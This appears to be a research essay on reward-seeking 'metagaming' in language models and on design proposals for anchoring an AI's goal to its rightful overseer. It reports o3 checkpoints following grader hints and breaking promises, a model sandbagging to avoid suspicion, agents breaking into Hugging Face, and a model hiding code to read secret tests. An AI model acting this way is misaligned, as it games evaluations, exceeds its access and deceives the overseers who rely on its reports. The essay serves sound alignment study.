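Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI reports that as it trained o3 and some newer models with reinforcement learning to make them better at tasks, they reasoned more about how a scenario was graded, rewarded or overseen. OpenAI calls this reasoning "metagaming" and reports that it increased in tests of alignment, tests of ability and games.

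Højmark and colleagues examined two checkpoints of o3, copies saved during training but before its safety training. On tests meant to bring out reward-seeking, the checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The second figure is higher, so in some transcripts the model aimed its final action at the grader without reasoning explicitly about it.

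In one case, Højmark and colleagues asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. The request came with a stray block of data showing a "grader" that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar set-up and several attempts to stop the model from following the hint. The researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, and the late checkpoint decoded it in its chain of thought and followed it anyway. They also told the model not to follow the hint, in increasingly emphatic terms, but it still did some of the time. When they told it that people would review its reasoning every time it exploited the hint, it sometimes concluded that they were bluffing. The released version of o3, which had been through safety training, followed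 the hint less often than the late checkpoint.

The model acted on what it had worked out about the scoring rather than from simple habit, since few training tasks can have required a model to decode Brainfuck to learn which number to print. It is less clear whether the model wanted a high score for its own sake, and one of the researchers concluded that "we can't tell what it is". A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that only a model close to a pure reward-seeker would follow the hint so openly, because a schemer would hide its misalignment. The researcher replied that no training had yet penalized the checkpoint for looking misaligned, so even a schemer would have had little reason to hide.

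A model's reasoning is often ambiguous between seeking reward and trying to please someone. According to a comment on Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), the model often finds an interpretation on which the misaligned action is what its developers really wanted. If the model believes this, it could have a deferential goal and a false belief about the developers. But if it reaches that interpretation whenever reward is at stake, the appeal to the developers' wishes may have little effect on what it does, even though the transcript contains the same sentences.

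Some newer models also represent grading without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues summarise two of Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes with its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 internally represented tasks that were easy to exploit differently from other tasks. Pushing the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

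That last result shows that the representation of the grader affected what Fable 5 did, but not that the model's goal was about the grader. A bookkeeper who wants accurate books may still think about what the auditor will check, and would probably get worse reviews if she stopped doing so.

In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers without authorisation. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A desire for the highest score doesn't explain this by itself, because the model also cared what a person would conclude from the score, either because it wanted the score to stand or because it wanted to hide what it had done.

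Metagaming may be rare in ordinary use. According to figures quoted in the comments on *A Toy Environment*, reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of recent internal conversations with OpenAI's coding tool, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ordinary ChatGPT use. One of the researchers suspects these figures are, if anything, too low. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post critical of the work on metagaming, quotes the researchers as saying that metagaming "does not in itself cause harm".

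### Changing what the grader rewards

To test whether a model's beliefs about its grader control its behavior, a researcher has to change those beliefs and observe the effect. The simplest way is to put new information in the prompt, but models tend to recognize the attempt. When Højmark and colleagues told a model about a conflict between its grader and its users, it chose to side with the users because it expected graders to reward that. Another model, GPT-5.5, treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the users' style.

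So the researchers trained the belief into the model instead. For each claim, they generated about 4,600 documents from an imaginary world where the claim was true, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one, a speaker at a staff meeting quotes the head of OpenAI as saying that double quotation marks are a commitment and not just a matter of style. The documents describe what various parties prefer but never show an AI complying with those preferences, so a model can't learn to comply by imitation.

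Teaching a model one belief about the grader isn't enough to show that it aims to please the grader. If it starts using double quotes after learning that the grader likes them, it may have inferred that users like them too. A model made this kind of inference in an early trial. The researchers had trained it to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership must want to obey European law.

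They therefore set the grader against another party. Let G be the grader, D the other party, and f a feature of the code such as double quotes. One copy of the model learns that G prefers f and D prefers its opposite, ¬f. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy's code has the feature, the gap in the grader's favour is

Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − logit R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f),

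where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model's style follows the grader more than D. Taking logits stops the gap from shrinking merely because nearly all the code, or hardly any of it, already has the feature.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and this version had learned its new preference least well of the three.

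They then tested four checkpoints of o3 from before safety training, using three features of coding style. They set the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another in every combination. To do this, they retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average across the copies and task sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party opposed it. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the gap changed comparatively little.

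A similar trend appeared in a task where more was at stake than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish the work without that tool. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while the leadership demanded honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each group broke its promise, and the last column applies the formula for Δ to these rates.

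| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before this extra training as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task. After learning that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise nearly every time. We'd expect this of a model that already believed its grader rewarded finishing. On a second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report to regulators, the gap between the effects of the two beliefs was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

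The late checkpoint was responding to what it believed about the grader, and in the more damaging condition it followed the grader against the stated wishes of the people who ran the company. Neither a habit nor a wish to finish the task explains these results very well. The checkpoint could have finished the task in both conditions by breaking its promise, but in one of them it nearly always kept it.

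### How far the result can be trusted

Højmark and colleagues examined whether the later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, along with several other explanations, and found none that adequately accounted for the trend. The flat results for conflicts without the grader don't rule out better absorption by themselves. If a model gives users and leadership equal weight, the gap between them stays near zero however well it remembers the documents, but better memory would still widen any preference it already had for the grader.

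The models may also have recalled one party's preference more readily than the other's. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader preferred single quotes but didn't mention that the leadership preferred double quotes. If it had forgotten the leadership's preference, it didn't choose the grader over the leadership. In another transcript, though, the same checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would still run its tests, and broke its promise.

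*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* points out that training a model on documents to give it a belief could also undo some of its safety training, so that the model misbehaves for reasons unrelated to the belief. The method sometimes produces the wrong belief, too. The researchers once tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that a high score on a test of ability would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. In some of its reasoning, Kimi assumed the developers had already done this, and did badly on purpose because it thought it was no longer clever enough to do well.

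The evidence for the trend comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the copies tested never went into public use. The method also compares the influence of only those parties that the researchers chose, so it could miss a stronger influence, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models.

### What reward hacking adds

A model that exploits its tests might have learned one trick, such as skipping every difficult check, or it might have learned to care about what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues were able to compare these possibilities using two models from Redwood Research, which had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks graded only by tests. Both models had learned to edit the tests. Neither had received special training on quotation marks or loops, and the documents didn't mention editing tests.

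If each model had learned only a trick for exploiting tests, beliefs about the grader's taste in style should have affected it no more than they affected the original model. On one feature of style, the average gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 percentage points to 86. Training it to exploit tests had therefore also changed choices unrelated to tests, which is hard to explain as a single habit. For Kimi, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that the training had affected Kimi less deeply. The difference might also arise because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, and Kimi isn't an OpenAI model.

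Højmark and colleagues describe two relevant studies from 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues used invented documents to give a model beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the model then acted on those beliefs. In Anthropic's study of reward hacking in production training, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can lead it to misbehave in unrelated situations.

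Højmark and colleagues interpret that spread of bad behaviour as a sign that models come to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task. The spread could also be a general change in conduct that isn't directed at anything in particular. A clerk who gets away with fiddling his expenses and then starts lying to his friends has not necessarily acquired a goal about expenses.

A technique called inoculation prompting partly supports the connection with intent. Developers tell the model during training that the behaviour they are rewarding is what they want, and this reduces the harmful spread to some extent. The same reward has different effects depending on whether the model thinks it is defying anyone, so what it learns must depend partly on what it believes its developers want. The harmful spread also doesn't always appear. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*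 quotes the metagaming researchers as saying that they ran some of the Anthropic study's tests and found no misaligned behaviour. They add that successful reward hacking remained very rare over the stretch of training they examined.

Outside experiments like these, the clearest case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skill. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

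The agents had already found a way to generate the passwords that counted as answers. If they had wanted only to produce an answer, they could have stopped there. They went on because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way. Like the late o3 checkpoint, they acted on a belief about the scoring, but no researcher had planted theirs. Some agents also ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. An agent interested only in its own score would have little reason to do that unless it thought its chances were already ruined, as some of them did.

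Højmark and colleagues also cite METR's tests of the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test set. This deliberate use of the grading process is more than a habit of deleting checks. It is still compatible with wanting to solve the task by any available means, because knowing the secret tests helps with that too.

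### Changing who controls the reward

The o3 results are good evidence that a belief about the grader can determine what a model does. They don't show what the model counts as "the grader", because the experiments changed only the grader's preferences and kept it the same kind of OpenAI program throughout. A model attached to that particular program would have behaved just like a model attached to whatever assigns its reward. Similarly, a sailor who obeys Ruiz and a sailor who obeys whoever is captain behave alike until someone else takes command, even if Ruiz's opinions change.

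For the bookkeeping assistant, this means changing who controls the reward while keeping the task the same. The company could use a choice with no moral weight, such as whether dates begin with the day or the month. Alice likes the day first, which is how the assistant has learned to write dates, and her colleague Bob likes the month first. The company makes several copies of the assistant and gives each a different belief about the scoring.

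One copy learns that, through a clerical error, training now uses Bob's scores instead of Alice's, and that Bob scores by his own taste. Another copy learns of the same error, and also that a fault in Bob's software gives higher scores to Alice's style without his noticing. A third copy learns that Alice still gives the scores but now prefers putting the month first. The table shows what each copy should do, depending on what the original assistant learned.

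| What the assistant has learned | Bob's scores count | Bob's scores count, but a fault favours Alice's style | Alice's scores count, and she has changed her mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To do what Alice wants | Day first | Day first | Month first |
| To do what the person who controls its scores wants | Month first | Month first | Month first |
| To get high scores | Month first | Day first | Month first |
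| A habit of putting the day first | Day first | Day first | Day first |

No two rows are the same, so if an assistant's answers matched one row exactly, that would rule out the others. A goal to serve "the person the company appointed to score my work" would give the same answers as a goal to serve Alice, because the company never appointed Bob. The company could distinguish these two goals by giving another copy of the assistant the belief that Bob had been properly promoted into Alice's job.

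An assistant that wants only to finish the ledger has no reason to change how it writes dates, so it would resemble the assistant with a habit. The company could tell them apart by blocking the usual way of finishing the ledger. The assistant with a habit would then fail, while the one that wanted the ledger finished would look for another way, regardless of who controlled the scores.

A real model would probably show a mixture. The company could measure how often the assistant puts the month first when Bob's scores count, and compare this with a copy that believes Alice's scores still count and that her taste hasn't changed:

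Δ = logit R(Bob controls the scores) − logit R(Alice controls the scores).

Everybody's wishes are the same in both terms, so a large gap would mean that control of the reward affects whom the assistant serves. The copy with the faulty software would then help to show whether the assistant was serving Bob or pursuing a high score.

The clerical error helps separate what the model's goal pointer picks out from the effects of its other aims. If the company described Bob as a thief, like Mallory, a model with good safety training might refuse to follow him because it disapproved of theft. That would be welcome, but it would reveal the strength of the model's other aims rather than what its goal pointer picks out. If the company described Bob's control as official, the model might follow him out of loyalty to the company. An error that the company would want to correct avoids both problems, as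 long as the model doesn't infer that management secretly approves of it.

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests a related experiment that would change a model's beliefs about the consequences of pleasing or displeasing its graders. Højmark and colleagues' results can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it to protect some other goal. In the date experiment, another copy could learn that Bob's scores will appear on the screen as usual but will never again change the assistant or affect what the company does with it. An assistant that wanted high scores for their own sake would still put the month first, but one that sought them to keep training from altering it would no longer have a reason to.

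The company could also give a model such beliefs without documents, by writing the first lines of the assistant's chain of thought, beginning with a recollection that Bob now controls the scores, and letting it continue from there. This takes fewer resources, but it wouldn't work well for reasoning the model doesn't put into words. Researchers could also try to change the belief by adjusting the network's internal activity, although nobody knows whether that can be precise enough to convey "Bob controls my scores, and Alice does not".

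Whichever method the company uses, it has to check that the belief affects the assistant's work. Højmark and colleagues' models could often answer direct questions about what the grader liked but fail to think of it during a programming task. If the assistant can explain exactly who Bob is when asked but never thinks of him while filling in the ledger, it will keep putting the day first, and the company may mistake its forgetfulness for loyalty to Alice.

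## Changing the description to exclude the wrong entity

Suppose the company runs the date experiment and learns that its assistant serves whoever enters its scores. Mallory hasn't stolen anything yet, so the company can still change the goal. It wants a description that fits Alice, will never fit Mallory, and preferably will fit Bob when he properly takes over Alice's job. It then has to get that description into a network whose parameters nobody writes by hand.

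### Fixing the referent at one moment

"The person who enters my scores" refers each day to whoever enters them that day. The company could try to make the description apply only once. In his 1978 paper "Dthat", David Kaplan invented a word that does this in language. Putting "dthat" in front of a description makes a term that refers directly to whatever the description fits when the speaker uses it. Suppose John is the only spy. "The spy is suspicious" is true of an imagined situation if whoever is the spy there is suspicious. "Dthat [the spy] is suspicious" is true of that situation if John is suspicious there, even if he is not a spy there.

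The word "actual" can have the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* discusses descriptions such as "the famous humanist most closely associated, in the actual world, with the Italian Renaissance". That description still picks out Petrarch when we talk about a situation in which he died as a baby.

A rigidified description picks out, in every situation, the entity that satisfies it in the actual situation at a fixed time. If d(w) is the satisfier of D in situation w, and w₀ is the actual situation at the fixed time, then the satisfier of the rigidified description is

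d*(w) = d(w₀), for every w.

If w₀ is an ordinary day during training, the rigidified description always refers to Alice. Mallory can't change that by stealing a password, and the assistant can't change it by having the scoring job transferred to Dan. The company doesn't need to know exactly which description its assistant has learned. "The person typing at the scoring console" and "whoever decides the number that training uses" can pick out different people after a theft, but both fit Alice on an ordinary day, so their rigidified versions always refer to her.

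Rigidifying also makes any existing mistake permanent. "The scoring program" would keep referring to the program, and if Alice's deputy had secretly typed all the scores, the goal would permanently be about the deputy. Kaplan noticed a similar risk for speakers, since someone with a false belief can point at the wrong thing and will then be wrong about what he himself has said.

The fixed time is essential because Mallory's theft happens in the actual world, so "the person who actually enters my scores" fits her as soon as she sits down. Adding "now" won't help if the assistant works out the whole phrase again each morning. As Kaplan explains in *Demonstratives*, the rule for a word like "now" or "today" stays the same, but what the word refers to depends on when someone uses it. To repeat on Wednesday what you said on Tuesday with "today", you have to say "yesterday". So the assistant must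 either store the result of applying the description, such as a file on Alice, or put a date in the description.

The assistant must also be able to recognise her. A philosopher who imagines Petrarch as a baby can stipulate that the baby is Petrarch, but the assistant can't stipulate who is at the console. It has to rely on a login, a voice or a way of writing, and Mallory might imitate all of these. If she fooled it, the assistant would be making a mistake by its own standards and would stop obeying Mallory when it learned the truth, which is already better than the original goal.

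The drawback is that the assistant will keep trying to please Alice after she retires and Bob takes over. The company could change the description to "Alice, or whoever she has named to succeed her". Bob would then satisfy it, but so would Mallory if she tricked or threatened Alice into naming her.

Training is unlikely to produce a rigidified goal by itself. As long as Alice enters every score, an assistant that follows today's scorer and one that follows last March's scorer earn the same reward. Changing the scorer doesn't help, because if Bob takes over for a week and gives high scores for doing what Alice likes, an assistant that follows today's scorer will also do what Alice likes.

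### A condition on the past

The company might prefer a goal to serve "whoever set up my training", because Mallory can steal a password but can't change who set up the assistant's training last year. This description excludes thieves, bribers and anyone the assistant might install. If it picks out the company rather than one of its engineers, the assistant can also follow Bob, because the company can tell it to.

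Many things played a part in setting up the training. The directors paid for it, an engineer wrote the software, and Alice wrote the criteria. Names raise a similar difficulty. Raatikainen reports in *Theories of Reference* that Michael Devitt wants reference to depend on causal contact wherever possible, but still accepts that a person who introduces a name must use some general category, such as "animal" or "material object". The assistant's goal would need a category too, and "person" would leave several candidates.

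The description "whoever my goal was about when training first produced it" can't be what first determines whom the goal is about. Raatikainen explains why descriptions of this sort can't introduce a name. Nobody launching a ship can identify it as "the thing to which 'Titanic' refers", because the name doesn't refer to anything yet. Likewise, while training is still forming the goal pointer, it has no earlier object to inherit. Something else must first link the goal to a person, perhaps an ordinary description like "the person whose judgements decided my scores", and the secret deputy could satisfy that.

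Causal descriptivists defended their view of names by including the chain of speakers in the description. Adding a historical condition to the description of a goal does the same thing, and the wrong entity might meet that condition too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who points at an old painting and coins "Originalowner" for whoever first owned it in any given possible situation. The pointing ties the word to one painting, but the word picks out different people in different situations. Similarly, if Mallory copies the assistant and trains the copy further in her own office, "whoever set up my training" may fit her in the copy's case. It would also fit somebody who trained a copy inside a simulation.

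The history might determine which entity the goal is about even if the assistant doesn't represent that history. But, as with the two duplicates at the console, that alone wouldn't affect whose invoices the assistant pays. The history can guide the assistant's choices only if it appears in the assistant's world model, where it works as a description.

All the episodes in a single training run share the same history, so the scores never depend on whether the assistant cares about that history. The company could invent histories, telling the assistant in different episodes that different firms had set up its training, and reward it each time for serving the firm it was told about. But the assistant might learn to serve whichever firm its instructions name, and Mallory could then change whom it serves by writing its instructions.

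### Excluding tampering

The company could keep the original description and add an exclusion: "the person who enters my scores, provided that nobody has tampered with the scoring". This is hard to apply because Mallory and Bob both change the password, log in from a new desk and reward different work. The difference is that the company agreed to Bob's changes. If "tampering" means a change that the company wouldn't accept, the assistant must already know whose agreement counts, which is what the description was supposed to tell it.

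A list of forbidden acts avoids this circularity, but the list has to be complete. Abram Demski points out in *Stable Pointers to Value II* that punishing a system for interfering with its reward circuits has the same weakness as labelling videos of bridge-building as failures, because the trainers can't foresee every trick.

A simple calculation shows how quickly a good list can fail. Suppose that each possible method of tampering has a 99% chance of being on the list, independently of the others. If Mallory or the assistant can think of m methods, the chance that at least one is missing from the list is

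1 − 0.99ᵐ.

If each method independently has a 1% chance of getting past the list, the chance that at least one does is 1% for one method, about 63% for a hundred, and over 99% for five hundred. Real methods aren't independent, and a general rule such as "ignore scores from an unregistered device" may cover many at once. Still, a list that stops an ordinary thief may not stop a capable system that is looking for a way around it.

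Another weakness of training is that the trainers can give low scores only to the tampering they notice, so the assistant may learn to avoid only that kind. Demski thinks this kind of repair can lead to patch after patch, until a change of perspective makes them all unnecessary. His example is scoring future states by the present reward function, but he adds that designers then end up writing new patches at a higher level.

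### Asking people about imagined cases

Demski proposes that people judge the system's hypotheses about what its goal should be by answering questions about imaginary cases. The system learns to predict their judgements when it chooses between hypotheses, though Demski isn't sure exactly how this should work.

The assistant might describe a day when Mallory has stolen the password and locked Alice out, and ask Alice whose wishes it should follow that day. Alice answers that it should follow hers. Her answer is evidence against the description "whoever enters my scores", because Mallory enters the scores in the story, even though Alice enters them when she answers. Ordinary reward couldn't distinguish Alice from whoever enters the scores, because anyone who rewarded the assistant for ignoring the scorer would be the scorer.

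People can also use imagined cases to distinguish good bookkeeping from "recorded for this system and labelled good", which they could not do with any set of labels. For example, they will say that a village shopkeeper who keeps perfect accounts is doing good bookkeeping, even if nobody in the village labels anything.

This method could be far more efficient than a list of forbidden acts. If each yes-or-no question halves the remaining hypotheses, ten questions reduce 1,024 hypotheses to one. The questions can also cover legitimate changes, such as Bob's promotion.

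But the people answering have to understand the questions. A network's hypothesis may depend on a distinction that has no word, and Demski calls explaining learned models to people its own Pandora's box. People may also give different answers when a case is strange enough.

The labelling problem can also return at a higher level. "Whatever the people who answer my questions would say" fits all the answers, just as "labelled good" fits all the labels. Alice can describe a story in which Mallory has bribed the answerers, and say that the assistant should ignore them. This rules out obeying the answerers in the story, but not whoever really answers the assistant's questions. An assistant with that goal would behave well until Mallory gained control of the real answers.

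Even correct answers might affect only the assistant's world model. The assistant could learn exactly what people would say about the stolen console and still do what Mallory wants. The company would need a procedure for making the assistant choose its goal by these judgements, and Demski's proposal doesn't provide one.

### Making reward hard to seize or hard to see

If the assistant's goal is reward rather than serving somebody, the company can try to make the reward impossible to fake. In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes quotes a proposal from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for "cryptographic reward tokens". The designers generate secret sequences of numbers before they create the AI, and build it to want those particular sequences. They keep the sequences secure and hand them over one at a time as long as the AI cooperates. Guards can quickly destroy the sequences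 if the AI tries to seize them. Rewriting its own sensors won't help the AI, because it wants the genuine numbers.

Bostrom also proposed making each token worth much more than all the later ones. The first gives the AI 99% of the most utility it could ever have, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. After n tokens, its utility is

1 − 0.01ⁿ.

An AI like this has little reason to risk the next token to gain a large future supply. Suppose that losing a token ends the supply, and let the utility still available be 1. If rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, it is worth at most 0.98, even if success would bring the AI all of that utility. If cooperating carries less than a 1% risk, it is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so cooperating is better, but only by a narrow margin.

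Because the margin is so small, the AI must trust its operators. Bostrom pointed out that they might change their minds, demand more, fail to recognise good work or become unable to deliver the reward. If the AI thought there was a 5% chance of this, cooperating for one token would be worth only about 0.94, and rebelling with a 2% risk of failure could be the better choice. He also noted that the scheme assumes the operators can tell whether the AI's work is good for them.

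The tokens guard against the assistant faking its own reward, but they don't identify the person who hands them over. The assistant will work for whoever holds them, whether Bob inherits them or Mallory steals them. Byrnes mentions dividing control so that several keyholders must act together, which would force a thief to rob or persuade more than one of them. He considers even this only marginally better than a reward button on a wall. He also points out that we can no longer assume, as Bostrom did, that developers will hand an AI a final goal, although he thinks training could rescue the central idea by making an AI want the tokens.

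Byrnes's other suggestion is to hide the reward. In his example, after the AI sends an email, the operators sometimes pause the AI, read the email and choose a score, then restart the AI with the reward going straight into its learning process. From the AI's point of view, no time has passed and nobody has pressed anything. It finds sending a good email satisfying, as a hungry person finds food satisfying.

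The assistant might then come to value well-kept books without forming any goal about Alice or the console. If Mallory took over the scoring, she couldn't redirect the assistant by announcing who was in charge. She would have to retrain it, which would take time and might attract attention. But even with the button hidden, a language model that has read about reward in pretraining could infer that somebody is scoring its work and form a goal about that person. Byrnes still considers this a bad plan for a powerful AI, and expects that such an AI would want to copy itself onto the internet, where it could gain power.

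### Treating reward as evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter propose an agent that uses reward as evidence about what is valuable, as a doctor uses a thermometer to find out whether a patient is ill. The agent doesn't aim at reward or at its source.

Like Daniel Dewey's value-learning agent, this agent assigns a probability C(u) to each of several candidate utility functions u. In one example, a chess program has two candidates. Losing is worth −1 under u₁ and +1 under u₂, and a neutral position is worth 0 under both. The program assigns probability 2/3 to u₁, which is the correct function.

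Suppose the program can rig its sensor to show a reward of 1 whatever happens. Without any restriction, it will lose on purpose and rig the sensor. A reward of 1 after a loss is possible only if u₂ is correct, so the program foresees that the rigged reading will make it certain of u₂, the easier standard to meet, and that it will then value the loss at 1.

Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the actions the agent can choose. Let B(r | s) be the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s. Let C(r | s) be the probability, according to its candidates, that s is really worth r. The agent may take an action only if, in every state s to which the action might lead,

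B(r | s) = C(r | s), for every r.

Losing with a rigged sensor fails this test, because the program is certain to observe a 1 but gives only a probability of 1/3 to a loss being worth 1. When an action passes, the agent can't expect it to shift its opinion towards any candidate:

Σᵣ B(r | s) C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ C(u) C(r | s, u) = C(u).

The agent can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't make someone more confident that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Under the restriction, the program values a loss at (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

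The designers don't have to list or define acts of tampering, which is a substantial advantage over exclusions. Everitt and Hutter also tested the idea in a simulation with 20 states and 10 candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state where a faulty sensor showed the maximum reward. The restricted agent calculated its probabilities from two states that the researchers knew were free of deception. Under most settings, the restriction left it only honest states to choose from.

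If the agent judged the future by today's probabilities, it would also lose its reason to manufacture evidence. But it would then have a reason to avoid learning, like the assistant that locks Bob out.

Everitt and Hutter prove their result only for an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and they acknowledge that it doesn't stop anyone else from deceiving the agent. They assume the reward is genuine unless the agent has deliberately interfered with it. Mallory's theft breaks this assumption. In their model, an observed reward eliminates every candidate that assigns a different value. Suppose the assistant is 99% confident that paying a fraudulent invoice is worth 0 and querying it is worth 10, and 1% confident of the reverse. If it pays one by mistake and Mallory gives it a reward of 10, it becomes certain that paying fraudulent invoices is right.

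The assistant might instead know beforehand how Mallory will score. Paying her invoice then fails the test, because the assistant is certain to receive a 10 and thinks that score has only a 1% chance of being right. Querying the invoice also fails, because Mallory is certain to give that action a 0. The theory assumes that at least one action passes, so it doesn't determine what the assistant should do if none does.

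No reward can eliminate the candidate "a state is worth whatever reward I observe in it" either. Everitt and Hutter recognise this and suggest that such candidates may start with too little probability to do harm. Whether they do depends on the starting probabilities, which the designers have to supply. The designers must also build the restriction into an agent whose probabilities they can look up. Scoring an ordinary network's work wouldn't teach it to obey the restriction.

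### Seeking approval for each action

An approval-directed agent chooses each action according to how much a person would approve of it, rather than planning to collect as much approval as possible over time. Paul Christiano developed the idea in the 2010s. One advantage is that a rough model of the person may be enough to avoid the worst outcomes. As Arbital's *Act based agents* points out, an agent needs only a very vague understanding of people to guess that a user wouldn't approve of being killed.

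Byrnes rejects Christiano's methods for building such agents but defends the idea itself in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). Following Demski, he compares it to scoring plans by the present reward function. An agent that judges plans by a person's present opinion has no reason to manipulate that person. For example, Alice might approve of anything after Mallory drugs her, but right now she is appalled by the plan to drug her.

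The real Alice can't judge every plan. Byrnes notes that a person considers several plans a second, and he expects useful AI to need billions or trillions of evaluations. The plans would also use concepts from the AI's world model that people can't read. The AI therefore needs a learned stand-in for Alice, which may come to differ from her.

The stand-in may also limit what the AI can do. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing new technology and has to decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A faithful imitation of a human supervisor offers no guidance, because the supervisor wouldn't know what the phrase meant. Developers in a hurry might prefer an AI that planned ahead without asking.

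Byrnes uses human pride to show that a capable mind can work this way. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he doesn't want to win it through deception, because he imagines Hugh being disgusted by the plan. This pushes Alex towards honesty even when he is sure nobody would find out, though other motives may outweigh it. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a safe design, and he has no plan for building one.

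In the analogy, Alex responds to what he believes about Hugh, whether or not the real Hugh values honesty. One commenter asked what would correct an AI if the approval it imagined drifted away from what was good. Another asked what would happen if an AI began seeking approval from a group of AIs instead of from people.

The bookkeeping assistant faces the same difficulty. If its stand-in is a good model of Alice, the assistant will refuse Mallory's invoices whoever is at the console. But if the stand-in keeps learning from whatever scores arrive, Mallory's scores will gradually turn it into a model of Mallory. If the company stops the stand-in from learning, the assistant will be safe from Mallory but will never take account of Bob. To avoid both, the company needs a rule that identifies whose judgements the stand-in should learn from.

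### Doing without a pointer

Finally, the company could try to give the assistant a contained goal, which specifies what good books are instead of referring to anybody's wishes. Mallory couldn't become the object of this goal by sitting at the console, because its object isn't a person.

The company would first have to get the standards right. Everitt and Hutter note that this is hard when the task involves a vague idea such as making people happy, and even harder when the designers can't interpret the system's internal picture of the world. Training can put some standards into a network, but a mistake in Alice's scores may also become part of the goal. If it does, telling the assistant about the mistake won't correct the goal. The assistant will understand that Alice wanted something different, but its goal doesn't depend on what she wanted.

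An assistant with a pointer can also adapt to changes, such as a new tax law or a new format that Bob wants, by reading the announcement. An assistant without a pointer needs more training, which it may resist for the same reason that a current-function agent may lock Bob out.

A goal of this kind can still contain descriptions of other things. "Pay genuine invoices" requires a way to tell which invoices are genuine, and "protect the company's money" requires a way to identify the company. Mallory could exploit these descriptions by registering a business with the same name as a real supplier. The company might compromise by building in a few firm standards, such as never paying without a receipt, and letting the assistant defer to Alice on everything else. If training gave the assistant those standards, Mallory could still change the date format but would find it harder to steal the money.

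The table shows how each repair would affect the assistant if the company managed to put it in place, and whether scoring the assistant's work could be enough to teach it.

| Repair | Mallory steals the console | Bob properly succeeds Alice | The assistant could take over the scoring | Could scores alone teach it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description fixed at one moment | Stays with Alice | Stays with Alice | Gains nothing | No |
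| "Whoever set up my training" | Stays with the company | Follows Bob if the company says so | Gains nothing | No |
| Exclusion of tampering | Rejects her if the exclusion covers her theft | Follows Bob unless the exclusion is too broad | Gains if it finds a method the exclusion misses | Only for tampering that trainers notice |
| Judgements on imagined cases | Stays with Alice if its goal follows people's answers | Follows Bob on the same condition | Gains nothing on the same condition | No |
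| Reward tokens | Works for her if she gets the tokens | Works for Bob once he has the tokens | Gains only if it gets the tokens | Possibly |
| Hidden reward | Carries on until her scores retrain it | Carries on until his scores retrain it | Sees no target, but may infer one | Possibly |
| Reward as evidence | May treat her scores as genuine | Treats Bob's scores as genuine | Gains nothing by faking scores | No |
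| Approval of each action | Refuses her unless the stand-in learns from her | Ignores Bob unless the stand-in learns from him | Refrains if the stand-in disapproves | Only in part |
| Objective built in | Keeps to its own standards | Keeps to its own standards | Gains nothing from higher scores | Only in part |
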